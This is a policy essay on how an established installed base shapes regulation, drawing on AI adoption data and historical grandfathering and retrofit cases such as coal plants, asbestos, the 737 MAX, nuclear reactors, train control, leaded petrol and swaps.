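Most organisations depend on AI far less than the Pentagon depended on Claude. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. So about 70% of the employees who use AI at work don't use it every day, and they probably wouldn't notice losing it for a day.

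In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. Most of the others could presumably lose AI without much damage, but profit is an imperfect measure of dependence. Suppose a company replaces ten support staff with an AI system, and competition forces it to pass all the savings on to customers. Its profit does not change, but if a regulator withdrew the system the next day, the company would have no one to answer customers' calls.

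These averages also don't show which users are most likely to resist. A software company whose engineers use AI all day will fight a ban much harder than a restaurant that uses it to write menus, and it has a trade association to help. Use is rising, so a rule that would disrupt few businesses today could disrupt many more in three years.

Essential services need a separate test because interrupting one can be dangerous even if few people use it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) distinguishes lock-in from the integration of AI into infrastructure, which lets a local failure spread. It lists power grids, water distribution, health care and transport among the places where operators are adding AI. This integration mainly makes it dangerous to withdraw an AI system suddenly, whereas lock-in adds expense even when the withdrawal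 is slow and planned.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone operations. A regulator who switched off a widely used AI model without notice could cause similar disruption if hospitals and airlines had no other way to do the work. There is little evidence that they depend on AI to that extent yet. The US military replaced Claude after using it in a war with Iran, but it had six months to do so and other models to switch to.

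### Rivals, victims and opponents

When customers can easily switch between AI models, a regulator has more power over one AI company than over the whole industry. If a firm's 100 employees each save two hours a week with AI, and their time is worth $50 an hour, the firm gains $520,000 a year. Suppose a regulator withdraws the model they use, and a rival's model is 90% as useful and costs $60,000 to install. The firm then loses $112,000 in the first year and $52,000 a year after that. If the regulator withdraws every model, the firm loses $520,000 a year.

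The firm therefore has much less reason to defend one unsafe model than to defend AI in general. Rival AI companies may welcome the customers who switch. A regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw a model that fails a safety test as long as other companies' models pass. The threat is weaker if all the models fail or depend on the same cloud provider, and it does not work on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

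Wide use also gives more people a reason to want rules. GPT-4o had devoted users, but Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had also used it before he killed himself in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. When OpenAI retired the model, it was introducing a system to estimate which users were under 18. People who have never used AI can also become opponents, such as when a company proposes a data centre near their homes.

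In October 2025, Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, went further by announcing that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories. Several families had already sued the company over harm to their children, and US senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

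The company counted minors as less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users, though children can lie about their age. They used the product heavily and many were attached to it, but the company still cut them off in less than a month. Adults who lost a tool they used at work would be harder to ignore than these children, who cannot vote and many of whose parents supported the restriction.

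## What happened where existing plants and products were exempted?

A legislature that expects owners and users to fight a rule can exempt existing plants and products and apply the rule only to new ones. The US Congress did this for coal power plants and industrial chemicals in the 1970s. In 2022 it gave partial relief to two airliners that Boeing had not yet finished.

### Coal power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions from new industrial plants. Large coal boilers begun after 1971 could emit only 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Congress left older boilers to the states, whose rules were usually weaker. In 1977 it added New Source Review, which required large new boilers to remove up to 90% of their sulfur dioxide. In practice, that meant buying a scrubber. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt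 boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run, according to EPA estimates quoted by Bialek-Gregory and colleagues.

About 1,800 large boilers burned fossil fuels in the United States in 1985, and 87% of them were exempt from the 1970 limits (Heutel 2010, *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*).

Congress expected the exemption to expire as old plants closed, because power plants were thought to last about 30 years. At a hearing on New Source Review, Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

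An old plant loses its exemption if the owner modifies it in a way that increases its emissions. Routine maintenance does not count as a modification, so owners had a reason to describe large projects as maintenance. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Instead of scrapping them, Duke replaced and redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

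Duke argued that the work did not count as a modification because the boilers emitted no more per hour than before. But they could now run for more hours a year. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not require EPA to use the hourly measure. Between 1999 and 2015, investigations of this kind led to settlements in which 275 boilers lost their exemption.

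The same rule could discourage improvements. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains that a more efficient boiler is cheaper to run, so its owner may use it more, which can raise its total emissions enough to trigger a review. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement made owners of vulnerable plants invest less in them, but found no clear effect on emissions.

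In 2003 the Bush administration tried to let owners replace more equipment without a review. A federal appeals court struck down the main part of the change in 2006. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, objected that the change, while encouraging some useful upgrades, would discourage others that would have happened anyway.

### Why it paid to keep old plants running

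Suppose a new coal plant can produce electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour, including the cost of building it. An old plant that has already been paid for produces it for $40, and that cost rises by $1 a year as the plant wears out. The owner will replace the old plant after ten years, when the two costs are equal. If a scrubber rule adds $10 to the cost of new plants only, the owner will wait twenty years. If the rule adds $10 to both, the owner will still replace the old plant after ten years.

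Suppose that without scrubbers the old plant emits 20 tons of sulfur dioxide a day and the new one emits 15, and that a scrubber removes 90% of those emissions.

| Who must have a scrubber | Old plant closes after | Average daily emissions, first 20 years | Daily emissions after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 years | 17.5 tons | 15 tons |
| New plants only | 20 years | 20 tons | 1.5 tons |
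| All plants | 10 years | 1.75 tons | 1.5 tons |

For twenty years, the rule that exempts old plants leads to more pollution in this example than no rule would. It offsets the extra pollution within another four years. The result depends on new plants being cleaner than old ones even without a scrubber, which Stavins considers typical.

Studies of real power plants support the first part of this reasoning, that owners delay closing exempt plants. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues compared exempt coal boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for state sulfur rules and for characteristics such as size and age. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

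The researchers estimate that the additional sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. Their 2022 working paper had put the damage at up to $65 billion, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the estimate of the delay. Exempt boilers are also older, and a statistical adjustment cannot remove every difference between old and new technology. Since older boilers are generally less efficient, the researchers think their estimate of the delay is too low.

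Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues studied coal plants in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012 in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, and found that plants retired later where the gap between the limits for old and new plants was wider. But Heutel cites an American study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing that found no significant difference in equipment age between states with and without exemptions for existing plants.

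Heutel asked what would have happened if Congress had ended the exemption in 1985. He modeled how each boiler's owner decides whether to scrap the boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and fitted the model to data from 1985 to 1995. Some boilers aged 16 to 25 were exempt and others were not, which helped him separate the effect of the exemption from that of age. In the simulation, owners scrap about 350 more boilers in the first year, and emissions are 60% lower by 1995.

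The 60% estimate depends heavily on how Heutel models the rule. When he models it as a tax on each boiler's total emissions, owners can respond by running old boilers less, and ending the exemption reduces emissions by only 5%. He prefers the larger estimate because the actual rule limited emissions per unit of fuel.

He also simulated making the rule 10% stricter while keeping the exemption. In the simulation, owners scrapped fewer boilers, as the theory predicts, but emissions still fell because owners built fewer new coal boilers. So there is good evidence that the exemption kept old power plants open, but much less evidence that it made the air dirtier than it would have been with no federal rule.

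Congress eventually put a price on emissions from old plants through the 1990 amendments, which created a market in sulfur dioxide permits. The market covered the largest boilers from 1995 and smaller ones later. In *Struggling for Context*, Oren (2016) uses such later programmes to argue that critics overstate the importance of the original exemption. Even so, old sources still produced about two-thirds of the country's sulfur dioxide when Varadarajan (2003) wrote about them.

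Many old coal plants closed after 2005, and researchers disagree about why. *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation* (Linn and McCormack, 2019) attributes nearly all the closures up to 2015 to electricity demand and natural gas prices. Drake and York studied 348 units that closed or switched to gas between 2008 and 2016, and mainly credit federal regulation and a campaign against coal. If Linn and McCormack are right, the exemption eventually mattered less because gas became cheap, which legislators in 1970 could not have counted on.

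### Chemicals already on the market

When EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies were already selling about 62,000 others in the United States. The Act let those stay on the market without a review. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that the agency could restrict an existing chemical only after finding that it would present an unreasonable risk. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making or importing a new chemical, and EPA could impose limits on it with weaker evidence.

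Some exemption was unavoidable. The audit office of Congress reported that EPA had reviewed about 10,000 new chemicals in its first fifteen years (GAO 1994). At that rate, EPA would have needed more than 90 years to review existing chemicals, and manufacturers could not have stopped using them in the meantime.

But Congress also made it hard for EPA to find out which of the 62,000 chemicals were dangerous. Before ordering a company to test a chemical, EPA generally needed evidence that it might be harmful or that many people were exposed to it. By 2006, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006). The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* counts only five chemicals whose production or use EPA had restricted under the Act.

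One of the five was asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a rule to ban nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The Act required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give enough protection, and the court held that EPA had not properly compared a ban with milder options such as warning labels. It also held that parts of the ban cost far too much. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

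EPA could still ban new uses of asbestos and a few products that companies had already stopped making. The court had struck down the bans on almost exactly the products that companies still sold. That does not show that the companies' investments influenced the judges, who were applying a cost test that Congress had written. But because banning a product that nobody sells costs nothing, the test favoured products with an established market.

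The exemption from review lasted 40 years. In 2016 Congress dropped the least-burdensome requirement, made it easier for EPA to order tests, and told the agency to review existing chemicals in order of priority. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines since then, for both new and existing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning. After an exemption is removed, the regulator still needs enough staff to review everything the law covers.

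In March 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. Eight American chlorine plants used it in their equipment. EPA gave them at least five years to replace it, and gave some owners of several plants up to 12. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan the following month. By then industry groups were challenging the ban in the appeals court that had overturned an earlier asbestos ban.

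Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the exemption did, because EPA tested so few of the chemicals. The asbestos figures give a rough idea for one substance, although sales of many asbestos products fell after 1991 even without a ban, as weak demand and lawsuits drove companies out of the market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators let manufacturers follow some older requirements when they update an existing design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each type of airliner by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of getting a new one. The changed aircraft must generally meet current requirements, but older requirements can still apply to parts that the change does not affect and to parts where an upgrade would be impractical or would not make the aircraft much safer.

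The 737 MAX is an amended version of the Boeing 737, which was first certified in 1967. Most modern airliners have a central screen that lists faults in order of urgency. The 737 instead relies on separate lights, sounds and messages, because its design is older than the requirement for a modern crew-alerting system.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The main cause was flight-control software that pushed the nose down because of readings from a faulty sensor, but the pilots also had to make sense of several alerts at once. In 2020 Congress prohibited the FAA from certifying any airliner without modern crew alerting after 27 December 2022. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, so they were exempt. Boeing was still working on the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and by late 2022 it was clearly going to miss the deadline for both.

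Boeing lobbied for months to have the deadline lifted (Shepardson, *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*, 2022). It had more than 1,000 orders for the two versions and reportedly threatened to cancel both (American Machinist, *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline*, 2022). Some unions warned of job losses (Claims Journal, *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver*, 2022). Families of the crash victims opposed the waiver, as did Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Congress attached the waiver to a bill that funded the whole government, which made it hard to vote against.

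Boeing also argued, on safety grounds, that pilots who fly several versions of the MAX could make mistakes if one had a different alerting system. This is a version of the railway gauge problem, since the aircraft already in use made it harder to give the next one a better cockpit.

Boeing's threat to cancel the aircraft was weaker than it sounded because the company had already spent most of the development money. It would have gained by finishing the aircraft as long as future sales covered the remaining costs, including a new alerting system. But Congress could not see Boeing's accounts, and the jobs at risk were real.

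The waiver came with conditions. The MAX 10 had to have two improvements:

- The flight computer would get a third measure of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft that crashed had two sensors for this.
- Pilots would be able to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings.

Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines must add both safety upgrades to the MAX aircraft they already have, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. Boeing must pay for the work (AIN, *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden*, 2022). So Congress weakened the rule for two unfinished versions but added a smaller duty for the existing fleet, which the 2020 deadline had not covered. Many people in the industry had expected this retrofit anyway, according to Aviation Week.

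Boeing then asked for another exemption, for an engine anti-ice system on the MAX 7 that could overheat and cause parts to break off. Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, objected that Boeing wanted to rely on pilots remembering to switch the system off. Boeing withdrew the request within days, soon after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. At the end of 2025 the FAA had still not certified either version, so the three years for the retrofits had not begun and there was no accident record from which to judge the waiver.

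### How an exemption creates its own defenders

When a rule applies only to newcomers, an exempt owner avoids the cost of compliance and can also charge more, because its new competitors have to recover that cost. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 billion a year to the cost of running any new data centre like the $10 billion one described earlier. If companies keep building under the rule, the price of computing will rise enough to cover the extra cost. An exempt data centre would then earn $3 billion a year above its running costs instead of $2 billion. If the government ended the exemption at the start of the data centre's six-year life, the owner would lose $6 billion.

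The owner might therefore support a strict rule for new data centres and fight hard against extending it to old ones. Existing firms similarly favour environmental rules that burden newcomers, as mentioned earlier. Stavins adds that environmentalists often support strict standards for new plants as a sign of progress. This support complicates the test proposed earlier, which treats a law covering only future systems as evidence that sunk investment was the cause. Such a law could also result from existing companies trying to keep others out, although they would gain from that only if they already had assets.

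Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998) estimated that the exemption saved owners of old coal plants about $9 billion a year. In October 1998, Senators Patrick Leahy and Joseph Lieberman introduced separate bills to bring old generating units under New Source Review. Leahy's would have given them ten years. Congress passed neither, as Varadarajan recounts. By Synapse's estimate, the owners could have spent almost $9 billion a year on lobbying to keep the exemption and still come out ahead. This does not prove that lobbying defeated the bills, since most bills fail.

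Exemptions for existing products can favor them even without any lobbying. A manufacturer that keeps using an old chemical does not have to notify EPA, but one that switches to a new chemical must. The notice was a fairly light burden, so it probably discouraged fewer replacements than the requirement to install a scrubber that cost tens of millions of dollars.

The effect of an exemption also depends on how long the exempted asset lasts. Stavins cites research on the stricter emission standards that the United States introduced in 1981 for new cars only. The standards made new cars more expensive, so drivers kept old ones longer, and carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards. By 1990 they were 4.5% lower. AI chips wear out or become obsolete even faster than cars, so an exemption for existing chips would probably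 do limited damage. But a data centre building could keep an exemption for decades if its owner were allowed to replace the chips inside it.

When existing plants and products are exempt, owners and regulators dispute what counts as new. Duke described rebuilding its boilers as maintenance, and Boeing had the MAX certified as an amended 737. An AI company with an exempt older model could likewise keep retraining it and adding tools instead of releasing a new one. The same problem arises under the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some systems already on the market.

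### When an exemption is reasonable

Fairness to owners who invested under the old rules is a better reason to exempt a plant that opened last year than one from forty years ago, since the older plant's owner has had time to recover the investment. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits. Fairness also does not require an exemption, because the government could pay owners instead. Masur and Nash (2010) treat compensation as the main alternative, and note that a change in the law can hurt employees and consumers as well as investors.

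A stronger defence is that the law might not have passed without the exemption. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016) describes the exemption of existing power plants as the result of political compromises. EPA has estimated that the Clean Air Act produced over $22 trillion of health benefits between 1970 and 1990, or more than $1 trillion a year. If Congress could not have passed the Act any other way, the exemption was worth having even if it cost the $65 billion a year given in Bialek-Gregory and colleagues' working paper. But nobody knows whether Congress would have passed the Act with only a ten-year exemption.

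Shavell (2008) argues that exemptions can be efficient even when politics plays no part. Suppose a factory causes $100 million of harm. An old rule requires a $30 million filter that reduces the harm to $40 million, and engineers then invent a $50 million filter that reduces it to $10 million. A new factory should install the better filter, because its cost and remaining harm total $60 million, compared with $70 million for the old one. But a factory that already has the old filter would spend another $50 million to prevent only $30 million of harm, so the government should exempt it from the new requirement.

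The argument for exemption depends on owners having already done something about the harm. A factory with no filter would spend $50 million to prevent $90 million of harm, so it should not be exempt. Many old coal plants were closer to that factory, because they had little or no sulfur control when Congress exempted them. By the same reasoning, an AI model that had passed an earlier safety test would have a better claim to an exemption than an untested one.

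Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, is more sceptical of exemptions. He sees a change in the law as a risk that companies can usually manage better than the government can, much like uncertain demand, prices or weather. Suppose a dirty design saves a company $1 billion, but there is a 50% chance of a rule that would force it to spend $3 billion on retrofits. The expected cost of retrofitting is $1.5 billion, so the company chooses the clean design unless it can count on an exemption.

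A promise of exemption can still be useful in taxation, as it was for Norway's oil royalties. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues for guaranteed grandfathering for certain tax changes. In safety regulation, though, the government usually wants companies to account for the possibility of stricter rules.

Kaplow's argument works only if companies can anticipate a rule, and there is some evidence that they can. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, studied almost every American fossil-fuel power plant over more than five decades. After 1970, state and local regulators pressed existing coal plants in counties with polluted air to clean up. The productivity of affected plants fell by 16% on average, but only plants built before 1963 had losses. In 1963 Congress had passed an earlier Clean Air Act, which gave the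 federal government authority to control air pollution. Officials hardly used that authority, but power companies seem to have taken the act as a warning and designed their next plants accordingly.

Some of their preparations reduced pollution, such as installing equipment that removed soot from the smoke. Others mainly helped the companies avoid regulation. The companies built taller chimneys, which spread the sulfur over a wider area, and they were less likely to put new plants in counties with pollution monitors.

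## Where were safety rules imposed after an industry was built, and what did it take?

Governments have sometimes applied new safety rules to existing industries instead of exempting them. The United States did this, at least in part, with nuclear power plants, medicines, railways, leaded petrol and financial derivatives.

### Nuclear reactors

A US reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run, and the NRC can change the licence's terms after issuing it. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire among the control cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The NRC adopted fire rules in 1980 and wrote part of them for reactors that had been running before 1979, since newer ones had to meet similar standards to get their licences. Reactor owners challenged the rules in court and lost.

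By then the industry had suffered a worse accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

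About 70 reactors were operating in the United States at the time of the accident. Over the following decade, their owners changed equipment to keep working in the heat, steam and radiation after an accident, and wrote new emergency procedures for every type of reactor, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*. Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported "substantial changes" but still had a list of unfinished work.

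Costs rose most clearly at plants that were still under construction. Reactors begun before the accident and finished after it had a median cost per unit of capacity, excluding interest, nearly three times that of reactors finished before it. New safety requirements were only one reason, since slower growth in electricity demand and poor management also delayed many projects. Utilities passed most of their costs on to customers, but state regulators made shareholders bear some.

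Owners complained that NRC staff kept adding requirements without weighing the cost. In 1985 the NRC responded with a stricter "backfit" rule (backfit is the nuclear industry's word for retrofit). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1985) found that staff were still imposing some retrofits outside the new procedures, and that people disagreed about what counted as one. A federal court struck the rule down in 1987 because, as the NRC explains, it was ambiguous about whether costs could affect the basic level of protection. The NRC then issued a clearer version, which treats retrofits in two ways:

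- If a reactor falls short of adequate protection, the NRC can order a retrofit whatever it costs.
- If the reactor is already adequately safe, the NRC generally has to show that the retrofit would bring "a substantial increase" in protection, in the words of the rule in the eCFR, and that this justifies the cost.

The second test mattered after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, when pressure and hydrogen built up inside the containments, the structures meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments. In 1972, a safety official at the NRC's predecessor had proposed to stop approving containments of this type. Joseph Hendrie, who later chaired the NRC, found the idea attractive but feared that it would call existing plants into question and could end nuclear power in the country. Existing plants were therefore an obstacle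 to this change seven years before the Three Mile Island accident.

After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended that these reactors have vents with filters, which would relieve the pressure while trapping most of the radioactive material. They would cost around $15 million a reactor. The staff calculated that a meltdown was too unlikely to justify the expense, so they based their case on the value of having several independent layers of protection. In March 2013 the commissioners required stronger vents at all 31 reactors but did not order filters. The vote was 4 to 1, according to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, and three of the four preferred to pursue filtering through a slower process. That process ended in August 2015, when the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking for public comment on filters, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey*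 (2015). Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, points out that most European reactors had had filters for years.

Filters for all 31 reactors would have cost less than $500 million, which the industry could have afforded. The main obstacle was that the NRC had bound itself to justify each retrofit.

### Medicines already on sale

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. The scandal still led Congress to pass a much stricter drug law in 1962.

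That law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready when the thalidomide story broke. Ramzanali similarly wants Congress to have AI bills ready before a crash.

The law also applied to existing products. The FDA had to assess the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, as FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. Companies could keep selling these drugs during the review. According to Camargo's *What are DESI Drugs?*, the FDA lacked the staff for this work, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 and began to act on the results in 1968.

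By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Some companies fought to keep their drugs on the market. Upjohn sued over Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and lost in 1970. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if the manufacturer had no evidence from well-controlled studies. Others thought the FDA was too slow, and in 1972 a court ordered it to speed up.

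The EPA made far less progress with existing chemicals, partly because it needed evidence of possible harm before it could order a test. The FDA could remove a drug if the manufacturer had failed to show that it worked, so drug companies had little to gain by withholding evidence.

Manufacturers paid for new studies or lost the sales, and taxpayers paid for the review. Losing a drug was usually cheaper than losing a power plant, because a company could use much of the same factory to make other drugs. Patients could often switch to another drug too. The review was incomplete because Congress exempted many drugs that had been on sale since before 1938.

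### Automatic train control

Positive train control uses radio and satellite positioning to track a train, and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. Federal accident investigators had been recommending some kind of automatic control since about 1969. By one estimate in The Verge (2015), positive train control could have prevented 145 accidents since that year that killed 288 people and injured 6,575.

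In 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later, Congress first required railways to install positive train control, which automatically brakes a train if the driver fails to stop for a signal. The law gave them until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

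The railways reasonably complained about the cost. Industry groups estimated that train control would cost $10 billion to $14 billion, and federal economists estimated the costs at about 20 times the benefits. At the industry's figures, even if the system had prevented all 288 deaths, each life saved would have cost $35 million to $49 million, ignoring injuries, damage and maintenance. That is close to the lower end of EPA's estimate for banning asbestos pipe, a ban that a court considered far too expensive. A court could not reject train control on those grounds, because Congress had required it by law.

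In September 2015, GAO's *Positive Train Control* found that 20 of 29 railways expected to finish installing the system one to five years late. Some had been slow to start, but they also had to develop equipment that worked on one another's tracks, and for about a year federal regulators had stopped them from putting up radio masts.

The railways then warned Congress that they would have to shut down services. The head of the public transport association predicted a "transportation crisis", and the companies wanted an extension by the end of October because an orderly shutdown would take weeks, METRO Magazine reported. Freight companies risked fairly little by making this threat, because they earned little from the passenger trains on their tracks and disliked carrying toxic chemicals, which exposed them to huge claims after an accident. But commuters needed the trains, and cities needed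 chlorine to purify their water.

Congress agreed in late October and attached the extension to a short-term highway bill. Five months earlier, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, in an accident that safety experts said the system would have prevented (Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*). The new deadline was the end of 2018, and regulators had to grant up to two more years to any railway that met certain conditions. Almost all the railways got the extra time (Progressive Railroading's *Railroads report PTC progress, but some face 'compressed' schedules to meet deadline*, 2020). In December 2017, another Amtrak train took a curve too fast at DuPont, Washington, on a line where the system was not yet working, and three people died.

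In December 2020, US railways finished installing positive train control, an automatic braking system, on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of route that the law covered. Their threat to stop service had therefore delayed the requirement by five years without weakening it much. Freight companies paid for most of their own equipment, while taxpayers and passengers paid for the equipment on commuter lines.

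### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 it and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the compound. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant that year, and New York's health board banned the fuel, according to a chronology in The Nation. Ethyl stopped sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General held a conference.

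At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that if the government did nothing, lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public noticed (quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). In 1926, a government committee that had examined 252 drivers and garage workers found no good reason for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for more research, but the government did not follow up, and sales resumed.

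Few cars depended on leaded petrol in 1926, so an installed base cannot explain the decision to allow it. One reason was uncertainty about the harm. *Ethyl lead gas history* also blames executives who falsely claimed that there was no alternative, although alcohol was one. Half a century later, leaded petrol was the standard fuel for more than 100 million American vehicles.

Leaded petrol lost its dominance because lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors planned to use to meet the much stricter exhaust standards of the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* explains that EPA required the sale of unleaded petrol in 1973 to protect the converters. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had an investment in lead to defend. Ethyl still did, and it sued EPA over a separate rule that reduced the lead in ordinary petrol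 for health reasons, but EPA won in court in 1976.

Owners of old cars did not have to retrofit them. New cars used unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol shrank as people scrapped their old cars. But some drivers put the cheaper leaded fuel into new cars and destroyed the catalytic converters, which gave the EPA one reason to act faster. In 1985 it ordered refineries to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year, at an estimated cost of $600 million a year. The last leaded petrol for cars disappeared by 1996, though small propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

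Refineries and drivers paid for the switch to unleaded gasoline, which brought large health benefits. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than 75%, according to Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000). The article also cites a 1985 EPA estimate that lead had been causing as many as 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In a swap, a common type, a company might agree to pay 5% interest a year on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 6%, the company receives a net $1 million that year. Neither side pays the $100 million itself, which is called the notional value.

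The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts traded on exchanges. In 1993 it exempted most swaps, which are similar contracts that companies arranged privately. By mid-1997 the main types of swaps had a notional value of $28.7 trillion and a market value of roughly $860 billion, according to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). There the agency asked whether swaps needed stricter rules, such as requirements to report them or set aside money to cover losses. It promised that any new restrictions would apply only to swaps made afterward.

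The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the stock market regulator objected within hours. Hawke, in *John D. Hawke, Jr., Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance*, explained to Congress how the inquiry could unsettle existing contracts:

1. In the Treasury's view, the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they counted as futures.
2. Futures were generally illegal outside an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them.
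3. The CFTC had no power to exempt futures based on certain shares and bonds.
4. If swaps were futures, existing swaps based on those shares and bonds could be illegal, and courts might refuse to enforce them.

Because the CFTC claimed authority over swaps, anyone losing money on one could try to avoid paying. The agency's promise to regulate only new contracts did not remove this risk, which came from the claim itself and not from any particular rule. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, thought a court ruling against swaps might have voided trillions of dollars of contracts.

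Congress could have protected existing swaps by declaring them valid, while letting the CFTC regulate new ones. But the Treasury and its allies proposed to stop the CFTC from making any new rules for swaps while officials studied the market. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, Summers also argued that the business was moving abroad, that the traders were sophisticated enough to protect themselves, and that supporters of regulation had to prove it was needed. These arguments applied equally to future swaps. The existing swaps gave opponents a good legal argument, but they opposed regulating new ones too.

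Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, warned in July 1998 that the proposal would stop the agency from acting in an emergency (Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). In September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged for banks to rescue it. Congress still temporarily barred the CFTC from regulating swaps. In December 2000, as part of a large spending bill, it permanently exempted most financial swaps from the agency's regulation. The law also prevented states from applying their gambling laws to these swaps.

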